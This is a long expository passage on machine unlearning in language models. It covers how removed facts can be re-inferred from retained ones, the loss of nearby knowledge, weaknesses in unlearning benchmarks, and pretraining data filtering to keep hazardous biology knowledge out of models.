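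One example shows how much the result depends on the judge. A model became unsure whether the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge could infer the forgotten fact from these two claims. That is a reasonable guess, but no sound rule would derive the target, because companies own many buildings that their best-known architects did not design.

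Wei and colleagues compared the judge's assessments with those of three doctoral students on 50 targets and found that they correlated strongly. Where they disagreed, the students had often missed ways to infer the target from sets of 50 to 100 facts, while the judge had sometimes missed a step in a chain of inference. Both mistakes would make a model look safer than it was.

### Choosing the cheapest removal

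A developer who wants to stop a model from inferring the target must first find all the ways to infer it from other facts, then choose which of those facts to remove. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for doing both. In its example, a model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from the fact that they have the same parents.

The program starts with the target's subject and prompts the model for related facts. It collects the people and things named in the answers and reads further candidates from the model's internal states, since the model may connect things that its answers do not mention. It then queries the model about how each candidate relates to the subject and repeats the process until it reaches the target's object. Another language model discards chains that do not support the target. On Gemma 4 31B, reading the internal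 states increased the share of targets for which the program found a supporting chain from 76 to 93 per cent.

The program then treats the remaining facts as links in a network and looks for the minimum cut, the cheapest set of links whose removal separates the subject from the object. If u(t) is the model's confidence in fact t, the chosen set is

$$C^*=\arg\min_{C}\sum_{t\in C}u(t)$$

where C ranges over all sets that block every chain the program found. In contraction theory's terms, this is an incision that uses confidence as a stand-in for a fact's value.

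That substitute is convenient but questionable. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident of Camila's marriage and 60 per cent confident of who Wyatt's father is. The fact about Wyatt's mother has to go in any case, and the method would also remove the fact about his father, because the model is less confident of it than of the marriage. Yet Wyatt's school may need to know who his father is. Confidence partly reflects how often a fact appeared in the training data, so the method tends to remove obscure facts, however much they matter to the people they concern.

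Wang and colleagues tested the method on relations between characters in the Harry Potter novels. They selected the 100 known facts with the most supporting chains, which makes this a hard test. The table shows results on Gemma 4 31B for one unlearning method, a version of NPO that also trains on a retain set.

| What the model had to forget | Examples in forget set | Forgetting score | Local knowledge | Reasoning |
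|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.814 |
| Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |

The forgetting score covers only the supporting chains, not the model's answer to the target question. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions about every fact in a chain. If the model now got any of them wrong or answered "unknown", the chain scored 1. Otherwise, the chain's score was the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 scored 0.25. They averaged these scores over the chains for each target, and then over the targets. A score of 0.583 therefore does not mean that the model forgot 58 per cent of the targets. If nine of a target's ten chains were broken, the target would score at least 0.9,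 provided confidence in the tenth had not risen, even though that chain alone might be enough to recover the target.

Local knowledge is the share of nearby questions on which the model's answer did not change. These questions come from facts within three steps of each target, excluding the supporting facts. The score of 0.844 therefore reflects only damage to facts that played no part in deriving the target, and does not count the intended loss of the 132 facts that the cut added to the forget set.

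The cut is a better compromise than removing everything, but it leaves many chains usable. One reason is that the program chose the cut using the 1,376 chains it had found, while the score covered 2,794 chains from a separate map of the novels. Another is that the unlearning method may fail to remove a fact in the cut. Both the search and the definition also assume that inferences run along chains. If Wyatt is a grandchild of Camila's parents and all her siblings are childless, he must be her child. A search for links between named people could miss this inference because part of it works by elimination.

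Forgetting extra examples accounts for some of the improvement. On the other model, Qwen3.5 27B, the same unlearning method scored 0.555 with the targets alone and 0.883 with the cut. Enlarging the target-only forget set to the same size as the set with the cut raised its score to 0.716, which leaves about half of the gain to be explained by the choice of facts. Performance also weakened as requests accumulated. The average score on Qwen across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

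### Whose inferences count

These studies disagree about who has to be unable to derive the target. Two evaluators who use fixed rules will get the same result, but the rules can be wrong. The second family rule fails for stepchildren. Another rule on Wu and colleagues' list treats the husband of Camila's child as Camila's child, although he is her son-in-law. Every false rule adds routes that do not lead to the target, and a developer who blocks them removes knowledge unnecessarily. The rules also omit any inference that nobody thought to write down.

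A test based on what a capable reasoner could infer from the model's knowledge covers more, but it misses inferences that rely on premises the user supplies. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that knows what ears, tails, stripes and large animals are, but whose developer has completely removed its knowledge of tigers. A user can still describe a tiger to it as a big, striped cat and ask questions about it. Removing the knowledge of stripes might prevent this, but the model needs that knowledge to reason about zebras.

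The argument applies even to a model that never saw the word "tiger", so better unlearning methods cannot solve the problem. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to control content must also filter the model's inputs and outputs. They ran no experiments, and the strength of their argument depends on how much the user has to know already. A tiger is easy to describe, but a user who could describe an unfamiliar laboratory technique in enough detail might not need the model.

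Bogen and colleagues apply the idea to privacy. A developer retrains a model without a woman's records but keeps those of people like her. A user then supplies the woman's address and demographic details, and the model infers something sensitive about her health. The model's knowledge of other people may be entirely legitimate.

We can include such users in the definition by adding their background knowledge B to what the model retains:

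$$k\notin\Omega\big((K\setminus U)\cup B,\,R\big)$$

A user like the man who threatened Camila already knows one of the two facts, so the model has to lose the other. But a public model has many users. If some know about the marriage and others know who the father is, the model must lose both facts to prevent any of them from inferring the target.

A user who knows both facts can derive the target without the model, so no removal satisfies the condition for that user. It would be unreasonable to count this against the model, so the condition should cover only users who could not already derive the target. Developers also need to consider what other information the system can access. A model with a search tool can look up the marriage, which has the same effect as a user supplying it.

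### Inferring what the training data left out

A model can also combine facts during training. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. The model could then say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. In other experiments, models trained on individual coin tosses could say whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

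If a data filter removed every document that named the city but left the distances, the model could still work out the name. A filter that looks for statements of the target would miss the distances, because they identify Paris only in combination.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) trained models on pairs of invented facts that had to be combined to answer a question, much like the marriage and father facts in Camila's case. Models that had learned the two facts from separate documents failed to combine them unless they could write out their reasoning. They could succeed without writing it out when one fact was invented and the other was a real fact they already knew. The models tested included GPT-4o, which is now old, so newer ones may do better.

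These results suggest that a model that has learned two obscure facts about a private family may not combine them without reasoning in writing. This offers little protection, because many current models reason in writing before they answer, and a user can always ask for the two facts separately and make the inference themselves. A model's failure to combine facts matters mainly when the worry is that it will reveal the target to someone who was not looking for it.

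### Keeping the premises and losing the conclusion

Suppose two facts A and B together imply C, and a developer wants a model to lose C but keep A and B. Some people argue that this is impossible for a model that can reason, because the developer would have to remove A or B, weaken the model's reasoning in general, or block only the inference to C. The first option removes knowledge the developer wanted to keep, the second ruins the model, and the third would probably fail. If they are right, developers can remove isolated clusters of facts but not an arbitrary selection from a well-connected body of knowledge.

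How many extra facts a model must forget depends on how many chains of facts support the target. Wang and colleagues chose targets with unusually many supporting chains, yet blocking those chains meant removing only about 1.3 supporting facts per target. A target with a single chain may require removing just one. A developer may not have to remove a whole premise either. If the model forgets whom Camila married but still knows that she is married, the second family rule no longer applies. So in theory, dropping a premise often removes little other knowledge. The greater loss in these experiments came from imprecise methods, which also damaged facts outside the supporting chains.

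The case against weakening the model's reasoning is much stronger. When Wang and colleagues used plain gradient ascent to remove all the supporting facts from Gemma, its reasoning score fell from 0.814 to zero and its local knowledge score also fell to zero, but its forgetting score was a perfect 1. The forgetting score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has lost the right facts or no longer works.

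The usual objection to patching is that training favours simple patterns, and "reason normally, except about these two facts" is not simple. The patch would then either fail when a user rephrased the question or spread to other inferences. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about training, and a better method might avoid both failures. Another objection applies whatever the method. If the model will state one fact in one conversation and the other in another, the user can draw the conclusion, and no change to the model's reasoning can prevent that.

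Patching can still be worthwhile for a narrower purpose. A doctor who knows two facts about a patient can avoid telling a visitor what the facts together imply. A model that did the same would protect Camila from casual users, but it would still hold everything needed to derive the target. By the standard Aslam and colleagues use, this is suppression rather than forgetting.

The argument therefore holds for determined users. If they can question the model freely and reason for themselves, the only way to keep the conclusion from them is to remove a premise, or enough of one, from the model.

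### How the five views treat inference

The table below shows the verdicts under the five views of the target, with the mother fact included. The verdicts for the view based on a named person assume that Camila's request covers everything that is even partly about her.

| The target is | What the model must lose | Can the two rules still derive the target? |
|---|---|---|
| A set of documents | whatever it knew only because of those documents | possibly, and the definition allows it |
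| Everything about a named person | target, mother fact, marriage | no |
| A question | target, mother fact, and the marriage or the father fact | no |
| Parts of what sentences say | target, mother fact | yes |
| An ability to cause harm | target, mother fact, and whichever other fact the attacker lacks | not for that attacker |

The view based on a named person selects one of the two minimal removals only by luck, because it takes no account of inference. If the model had also learned that Wyatt was a grandchild of Camila's parents and that they had only one child, neither fact would name her, but together they would identify her.

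The conclusion about parts of sentences depends on treating "mother" as a combination of being a parent and being a woman. "Camila's child is Wyatt" is then part of what it means for Camila to be Wyatt's mother. If being a mother and having a child were unrelated simple facts, the model could keep a sentence from which the target follows in one step. The view works best when the complaint is about what a model outputs. Someone who objects to a false accusation may only want the model to stop storing and repeating it, and may not object to the true facts that a suspicious reader might connect.

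For secrets and weapons, the purpose is to keep someone from finding something out, so the request has to cover knowledge from which the target can be inferred. If users can still infer the target easily, the developer has not achieved that purpose, even if the model never states it again. But counting every possible inference by every possible user would make almost any fact a candidate for removal. A usable request has to specify which users it should stop, what they probably already know, and how confident they would have to be for their guess to do harm.

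Given those choices, experiments could answer the remaining question. Researchers could give three groups of people the specified background knowledge. The first group would freely question the unlearned model, the second would question a model that had lost only the target, and the third would have no model. If the first group recovered the target no more often than the third, the removal was sufficient. If the second group also did no better than the third, removing the supporting facts was unnecessary. None of the studies by Wu, Wei and Wang included such a test. Their methods were applying rules to lists of facts, having judges rate such lists, or measuring confidence in individual facts.

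The result would hold only for the reasoning ability of the people and tools in the experiment. Wei and colleagues define forgetting relative to an adversary, so an unchanged model can meet the definition now and fail it later if its users get better software for connecting the facts it gives them.

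## Facts shared between subjects, and the loss of nearby knowledge

Camila's marriage would be hard to classify even if nobody could infer anything from it, because it is Xavier's marriage too. A paper with two authors raises the same problem, and so does a scientific fact that matters to both medicine and weapons research. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking a model that has unlearned biological weapons whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, could also be used as a weapon. Hu and colleagues think it is unclear how a good unlearned model should reply.

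### Three policies for a shared fact

A developer can remove shared facts, keep them, or keep only the part that is not about the target. Suppose Camila Flores wants a model to forget everything about her. The model has learned that she and Nora Lind published a paper in 2019 showing that a new dental resin lasts twenty years.

| Policy | What the model keeps | The view of the target behind it |
|---|---|---|
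| Remove shared facts | nothing from the sentence | everything even partly about a named person |
| Keep shared facts | the whole sentence | only what is entirely about a named person, by Perry's rule |
| Keep the part not about the target | Lind was an author of a 2019 paper showing that the resin lasts twenty years | parts of what sentences say |

Removing the sentence gives Camila what she asked for, but Lind loses credit for her work and dentists lose a useful finding. If the developer keeps it, Camila gets nothing. Under the third policy, which looks like the obvious compromise, the model names Lind and no other author, so users may believe that she wrote the paper alone.

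The compromise works less well for the marriage. Removing Camila leaves only the fact that Xavier is married, and he may want the model to keep his spouse's name. The compromise fails for Botox because the toxin's effect on nerves makes it both useful and dangerous. On the ability view, a developer would keep that fact and look for other facts to remove, ones needed only for a weapon. Sharing one mechanism with weapons does not make the rest of medicine knowledge about weapons, just as a remark about Maine's winters is not about Hawaii.

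If the target is a question, the question determines which shared facts it covers. Camila's authorship of the paper falls under "What has Camila published?" but not under "Who are Camila's children?" On the document view, the model may keep whatever it would have learned from the remaining documents. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) build a test on that principle in *DUSK*. They think that if a newspaper wants its report of an earthquake in Japan removed and Wikipedia also covers the earthquake, the model should lose the newspaper's wording but keep the facts about the earthquake.

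Jeung and colleagues' test set describes 120 invented professors in five documents, each written in a different style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has another 12 who appear nowhere else. After unlearning one document, a model should no longer be able to reproduce that document's wording or state facts about its 12 unique professors, but it should still be able to state facts about the other 108. Most of the nine methods tested could remove the wording, but they often failed to remove the unique facts without damaging the shared ones.

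In this test, a "shared" fact is one that several documents report, rather than one about several subjects. Camila's date of birth may appear in a hundred documents and still be about her alone. The rule therefore suits a newspaper's copyright complaint better than Camila's request.

### Unavoidable and avoidable loss

Suppose the developer has chosen a policy and run an unlearning method, and the model now does worse on questions about Lind. Some of this loss may be unavoidable because the policy requires the model to forget facts about her. A more precise method would have prevented the rest.

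A retrained model offers a way to tell the two apart. If A is a model's accuracy on nearby questions, then

$$A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{unlearned}}=\underbrace{(A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{retrained}})}_{\text{unavoidable}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{retrained}}-A_{\text{unlearned}})}_{\text{avoidable}}$$

If the original model answers 90 per cent of the questions correctly, a model retrained without the target answers 80 per cent, and the unlearned model answers 60 per cent, then 10 points of the loss are unavoidable and 20 are avoidable.

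Dolgova and Stich (2026) make this comparison for image classifiers in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and then deleted half the training pictures of couches. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Model | All new pictures | New couches | Retained couches | Deleted couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
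| Retrained | 72.1 | 49.6 | 99.7 | 47.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6 | 31.0 | 66.6 | 68.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 71.5 | 32.0 | 74.6 | 70.6 |
| Random labels | 67.9 | 50.2 | 88.2 | 73.2 |
| Local teacher | 70.8 | 43.0 | 97.4 | 53.4 |

Influence unlearning estimates how the deleted pictures changed the model's parameters and tries to reverse the change. The resulting model's overall accuracy was within a point of the retrained model's, but its accuracy on new pictures of couches was almost 18 points lower. Couches are only one of a hundred classes, so this drop barely affects overall accuracy.

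Gradient ascent and influence unlearning also removed too little. After unlearning, the models still recognised about 70 per cent of the deleted couches, while the retrained model recognised 47 per cent. A developer who saw only this might run the method for longer, which would probably further reduce the model's ability to recognise the couches it was meant to keep.

Dolgova and Stich compare models on deleted pictures and make no claim about people or fields of knowledge. To extend their comparison to a whole subject, someone must first decide what to leave out, as with Spiderman. If the developer leaves out every sentence that mentions Camila, the retrained model will not contain the fact that she married Xavier, and losing that fact counts as unavoidable. If the policy is to keep shared facts, the retrained model will contain it, and the same loss counts as avoidable. Developers cannot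 use the test to choose a policy, only to measure how well a method carries one out.

How the developer removes data also matters. If the developer deletes the whole family newsletter, its recipes count as an unavoidable loss under the test, although editing Camila out would have kept them. A harder case is knowledge outside the target that the model learned from texts about the target. A model retrained without virology papers may be worse at immunology, which is one reason to look closely at any losses in science after data filtering. That loss would also count as unavoidable, although adding more immunology texts might make up for it.

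### What counts as a neighbour

Because retraining is expensive, researchers usually compare a language model's answers to nearby questions before and after unlearning. The result depends on what they count as nearby. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of neighbour in earlier studies. The first kind is people or things directly linked to the target. The second is those that only resemble it, as Leonardo Bruni and Petrarch resemble Benedetto Varchi, another Italian historian. The third is questions with the same wording, such as "When was Donald Trump born?" and "When was Benedetto Varchi born?". Earlier work found that unlearning harmed answers to this third kind most, even though these questions are not about the target.

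Choi and colleagues identified neighbours through links between Wikipedia pages and kept only those whose pages were among the ten most viewed over three years. A model has probably read about such people many times. Facts about an obscure cousin may be easier to damage, but this test would not include them.

In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) measure distance in a network whose links are facts. For example, the fact that Einstein won the Nobel Prize links Einstein to the prize. If a model has to forget this fact, they test whether the model still knows other facts about Einstein, but only those that involve a different type of relation and whose answers are more than three links away from the prize. His birthplace could qualify, but the place where he received an award could not. The locality score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the correct answers appears in the model's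 replies to questions about these other facts.

Their own method, NEDS, combines NPO with further training on ten facts closely connected to the target. By their measure, it removed the target completely from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, while locality fell by about 4 per cent, from 0.728 to 0.698. Plain NPO had a locality of 0.938 but a forgetting score of only 0.635 on direct questions.

The same method does much worse on RWKU, the test set about famous people, where the neighbour questions are closely related to the target. It lowered the neighbour score from 90.7 to 57.7, a drop of about 36 per cent. Plain NPO left that score at 86.7 but also forgot much less. Dahal and colleagues attribute the larger loss to neighbours that are entangled with the target. That is plausible, but on RWKU the method also had to remove far more about each person, and the training examples meant to preserve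 knowledge came from general tests rather than from topics close to the target.

On another model, Mistral 7B, NEDS raised the locality score from 0.653 to 0.839. Unlearning one fact should not teach a model others, so the score must reflect something besides preserved knowledge. Perhaps training on short answers made the model's replies more like the reference answers.

The choice of neighbours matters for training as well as testing. Li and colleagues, whose method MAGE builds its lists by questioning the model, compared their own neighbour questions with Wikipedia material as the text to be preserved. The average neighbour score was 0.690 before unlearning. With one algorithm it fell to 0.564 using Wikipedia material and 0.584 using their own questions, and with another it fell to 0.603 and 0.616. Their own questions therefore prevented about 15 per cent of the loss seen with Wikipedia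 material in each case, though forgetting became very slightly weaker. Dahal and colleagues found no such benefit from their chosen neighbours, since locality was 0.882 with them and 0.894 when 80 per cent were replaced with random entities. But the forgetting score for direct questions in those runs was below 0.1, so there may have been little damage to prevent.

### Questions that combine forgotten and retained facts

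Most test sets have separate questions for forgotten and retained facts. In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) combined questions from TOFU to cover two fictional authors at once, one the model should have forgotten and one it should still know. A retrained model made up an answer about the forgotten author and answered correctly about the other.

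The unlearned models did neither. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused to answer at all. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to sort incoming questions, treated the whole question as harmless, and the model named both authors. Each method had done well on the retained questions alone. Gradient ascent was more stable, but it had scored lower on those questions to begin with.

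When a test uses separate questions for what a model should forget and what it should keep, a method can score well by sorting the questions instead of removing knowledge. Thaker and colleagues removed nothing from the model but added a filter that searched each question and answer for the full name of an author the model was meant to forget, and blocked the reply if it found one. The filter blocked at least 99.7 per cent of the questions it should have blocked and none of the others.

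In another experiment, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2". The right answer was still there, and the original model's accuracy generally went up. But after unlearning with RMU, accuracy fell by 28 per cent, because the virus's name disrupted answers about unrelated subjects. RMU is a method from the WMDP project that pushes the model's internal states on hazardous text in a random direction.

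Hu and colleagues extended these experiments to four test sets. When they put a question about Harry Potter before one about another series of novels, the unlearned model's answer to the second question matched much less of the original model's answer. After gradient ascent, for example, the share that matched fell from 0.31 to 0.14. Scores on questions about famous people also fell by a factor of two to three or more. However, they did not report the same comparison for the original model, which may also word its answers differently when given two questions. In their own example, it gave one version of Euler's theorem when asked only about the theorem and another when also asked about a plasmid. Some of the drop may therefore not be due to unlearning.

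They also found that what lowers accuracy depends on the method. Inserting terms from the forget set as wrong options lowered RMU's accuracy from 61 to 50 per cent but hardly affected gradient ascent or NPO. The latter two methods had made the inserted terms less probable, which may have helped the models avoid choosing them. On these tests, simple methods such as gradient ascent often did as well as newer ones.

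In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked a model unlearned with RMU which pigment makes plants green. The model correctly answered "chlorophyll", but it produced a string of meaningless letters when a preface about biosecurity came before the question. On MMLU, the RMU model scored 56.4 per cent, but only 29.4 per cent when a WMDP question came first, which is close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

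The colour of plants would not count as knowledge about biological weapons under any of the five views, and there is no obvious reason why a model retrained without hazardous texts would lose it. This kind of loss is avoidable, and tests with separate questions do not detect it.

### Why nearby knowledge suffers

The same parameters affect many answers, so changing them to remove one fact can also change others. Dolgova and Stich work out how much for a simple case, a linear model that predicts a number from a list of features. If gradient ascent removes an example with features x_f, the expected squared error on a retained example with features x_q exceeds that of a retrained model by approximately

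$$c\,\sigma^2\,\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2$$

The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching features, which is larger when the examples are more alike. σ² is the amount of noise in the data, and c depends on the removed example and the length of the run, but not on the retained example. If every example is scaled to length 1, a retained example with a similarity of 0.9 has nine times as much extra error as one with a similarity of 0.3, because the extra error is proportional to the square of the similarity.

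Training on the retain set at the same time does not fully solve this. For a related model and a method that gives the deleted examples random labels, Dolgova and Stich prove that training on every retained example can restore agreement with the retrained model on those examples. The two models can still differ on new examples that resemble the deleted ones, so a retain set may preserve the facts it lists but not nearby facts.

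They identify the answers a method trains the model to give as an important cause of the loss of nearby knowledge. A classifier retrained without the deleted pictures of couches still recognises many of them, because it was trained on other couches. Random labelling instead trains the model to call a deleted couch a tulip or a rocket, which also changes its answers for similar pictures. Gradient ascent doesn't train the model towards a sensible answer either. If Camila's request covers a few facts about her work as a dentist, the equivalent mistake would be to train the model to give nonsense answers whenever dentistry came up.

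Ling and colleagues propose a similar explanation for internal states. RMU moves the states for hazardous text away from their original values, but not towards anything the later layers can use. When a harmless question contains a word from the hazardous field, its states move the same way, and the model can no longer answer it.

Two entities can be close inside a model without being close in meaning. A model represents more people and things than its internal states have dimensions, so it cannot give each one a direction perpendicular to all the others. For example, three arrows in two dimensions can at best point 120 degrees apart, which makes the squared cosine between any two of them 0.25, compared with 0 for perpendicular arrows. Unrelated entities may therefore overlap only because the model has too few dimensions to keep them separate.

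In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show that ordinary requests to forget some entities can damage knowledge of others when their representations overlap. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well models answered questions about entities that nobody had asked to remove. Requests concerning entities with strongly overlapping representations lowered the average score by 0.331 for the protected entities and by 0.082 for unrelated ones. The same number of randomly chosen requests lowered the protected entities' score by only 0.052, but these may have caused less forgetting overall, so overlap may not explain the entire difference.

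This could happen by accident, or someone could exploit it deliberately. A provider that checked only whether the model had forgotten the requested entities would see nothing wrong. Checking their neighbours on Wikipedia or in a network of facts might not help, since the damaged entity may have no connection to the request that a person would notice.

Conversely, a developer who later trains an unlearned model on harmless related text may bring back part of the target. Hu and colleagues took models that had unlearned Harry Potter and trained them further on text that did not contain the answers to the test questions. After unlearning by gradient ascent, and before this further training, the match with the original answers was 0.29. Text about the character raised it to 0.49, general text about wizards and magic raised it to 0.35, and meaningless Latin filler had almost no effect.

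### How much better methods can help

Methods that account for the neighbourhood have reduced avoidable loss, sometimes by a lot. Dolgova and Stich train a small network, the local teacher, on the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones, and use its predictions instead of random labels as the answers to train towards. The average difference from the retrained model across retained, deleted and new couches was 4.9 points, compared with 12.4 to 24.3 for the other methods. The improvement was mainly on retained and deleted couches. On new couches, their method scored 6.6 points below the retrained model, and random labelling happened to come closer.

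The similarity of the teacher's examples was essential. When the teacher was trained on random retained pictures instead, the unlearned model recognised only 20 per cent of the deleted couches, far below the 47 per cent recognised by the retrained model, which had never seen them. The unlearned model had therefore forgotten too much, even about the target.

Ling and colleagues' method moves the internal states for hazardous text towards nearby states from ordinary text. Both it and RMU scored about 56 per cent on MMLU normally. With a WMDP question placed first, it scored 43.0 per cent and RMU scored 29.4, so it avoided roughly half of RMU's drop. These results come from language models and Dolgova and Stich's from image classifiers, so the figures cannot be compared directly, but both methods improved results by choosing what the model should move towards instead of only pushing it away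 from where it was.

Repairing the damage to nearby knowledge can also restore what the model was supposed to forget. Li, Zhu and colleagues look for overlapping entities before unlearning and afterwards retrain the model on the damaged ones, with extra steps to keep the target entities suppressed. In a test on general facts with Llama 3.1, gradient ascent had reduced the score for the protected entities from 0.84 to 0.50, and the repair raised it to 0.80. But the score for the target entities also rose, from 0.38 to 0.59. On a Qwen model the target score barely changed, although unlearning had removed much less from that model.

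Better methods cannot reduce loss that the request requires. If Camila's request covers her marriage, a model that complies cannot tell people whom Xavier married. If the developer also removes the facts from which the target can be inferred, as in the minimum-cut experiments on Harry Potter, losing those facts is part of the task.

A test set can make the same demand without anyone noticing. Thaker and colleagues point out that under RWKU, a model should do badly on questions about the target and well on questions about its neighbours, which assumes that the two sets of questions do not overlap. RWKU does not specify which knowledge should be removed, so some combinations of scores may be impossible. Suppose Camila and Xavier are married, and the forget set includes a question about Camila's husband while the neighbour set includes one about Xavier's wife. A model can get a perfect score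 on both only by treating their marriage as two separate facts.

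## What attempts to remove hazardous knowledge have achieved

A developer who wants to keep knowledge of a hazardous field out of a model needs a rule that a computer can apply to hundreds of millions of documents, and in practice that rule defines the target. Researchers have based these rules on a list of words, a classifier's score, a Wikipedia label and the scientific classification of viruses.

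In most of these experiments, researchers filtered the data and then trained a model from scratch. The filtered model is therefore the same as the retrained model we used to separate avoidable from unavoidable loss, so by that test none of its losses are avoidable. Any useful knowledge it lacks is missing because of the rule for filtering the data, not because an unlearning method was imprecise.

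### A word list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to stop a model from learning the kind of biology that WMDP tests. They used a language model to pick out scientific terms from about 15,000 of the biology papers in WMDP's forget set, and kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences were in these papers rather than in papers on general biology. The final list had 6,178 terms.

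Their strong filter removed every document that contained two or more of these terms. The list includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", so the filter would remove a news report that used any two of them, whatever its subject. A weaker filter passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which could restore them. In a labelled test, the word list caught 98 per cent of the target documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were target documents.

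The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including a final stage with more scientific text. They then tested the models on two versions of the WMDP biology questions. The first version left out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the models rated each answer without being shown the others. Guessing would score 25 per cent on both.

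| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |

The model trained on data filtered only by the word list did no better than guessing when it rated each answer separately. On the multiple-choice version, its margin over guessing was 58 per cent of the unfiltered model's. The filters had little effect on general knowledge and added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. The main expense was training from scratch, and the project did its runs under a computing contract worth $476,000.

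The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens from the removed field, more than ten times as much as models that had undergone earlier unlearning methods.

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and compared six ways of scoring a document's harmfulness. One gave a large language model a written description of prohibited content, and another used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples.

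The researchers compared the methods on documents written by a language model, counting its answers to WMDP questions as harmful and its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions as harmless. The large model with the written description did best on this test. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. They suggest that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that a simple written description may not capture what counts as harmful.

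The researchers chose the smaller classifier and removed every document it scored above 0.939. The model's accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing would score 25 per cent, the model lost a third of its lead over guessing. Its scores on tests of harmless knowledge did not fall significantly. This is a modest effect on a model that knew little about the subject to begin with. They left how long the removal lasts to future work.

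### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents also removes the harmless text in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove only the relevant words. Their models were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medicine instead and tried to keep biology.

The researchers defined medicine mainly by the topics in three sets of exam questions. Their definition includes virology, neurology, human physiology and the drug industry, but excludes psychiatry, epidemiology, pregnancy and cosmetic surgery. A doctor would find this boundary odd, and it makes sense only because the researchers planned to measure forgetting with those questions.

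The researchers labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal states into many features that each respond to a particular kind of content. They used a language model to identify the medical features from their descriptions, and about 600 remained after a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Its neighbours also counted if they activated one, so that the label could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". The researchers then trained a small classifier to imitate these labels across the whole training set.

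About 77 per cent of documents contained at least one medical token. A document-level classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering by token could therefore keep much more harmless text than removing whole documents. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In another, it did not learn to predict them and saw a blank marker in their place.

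Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much computing the filter wasted. Suppose that training a filtered model with an amount of computing C gives a certain loss on medical text, and that an unfiltered model reaches the same loss with a smaller amount C₀. The slowdown is then

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C}{C_0}$$

In models with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing whole documents. The slowdown grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and showed no measurable loss in other subjects. Their written answers about health were often nonsense, such as one model's claim that botulism is caused by bullying, peer pressure and social media.

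In this case, removing medical knowledge made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, although Barez and colleagues worried that a model without knowledge of a danger might fail to recognise it. After the same refusal training, the model trained with blank markers refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. It only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material. Token-filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have more difficulty applying different rules to different parts of a removed field.

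### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Both kinds of filter depend on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tolerates more labeling mistakes. The method lets the model learn the target but confines that knowledge to a small set of parameters, which the developer can later set to zero.

One experiment tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The target was every article for which Wikipedia's topic classifier gave biology the highest score, about 3.7 per cent of the text. Since each article got only one label, an article on a medicinal plant could count as biology or medicine, but not both.

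During training, the biology articles changed only the reserved parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, the program switched off the reserved parameters so the model learned to work without them. The rest of the text could change any parameter. Once the reserved parameters held some biology, unlabelled biology text also tended to change those parameters most.

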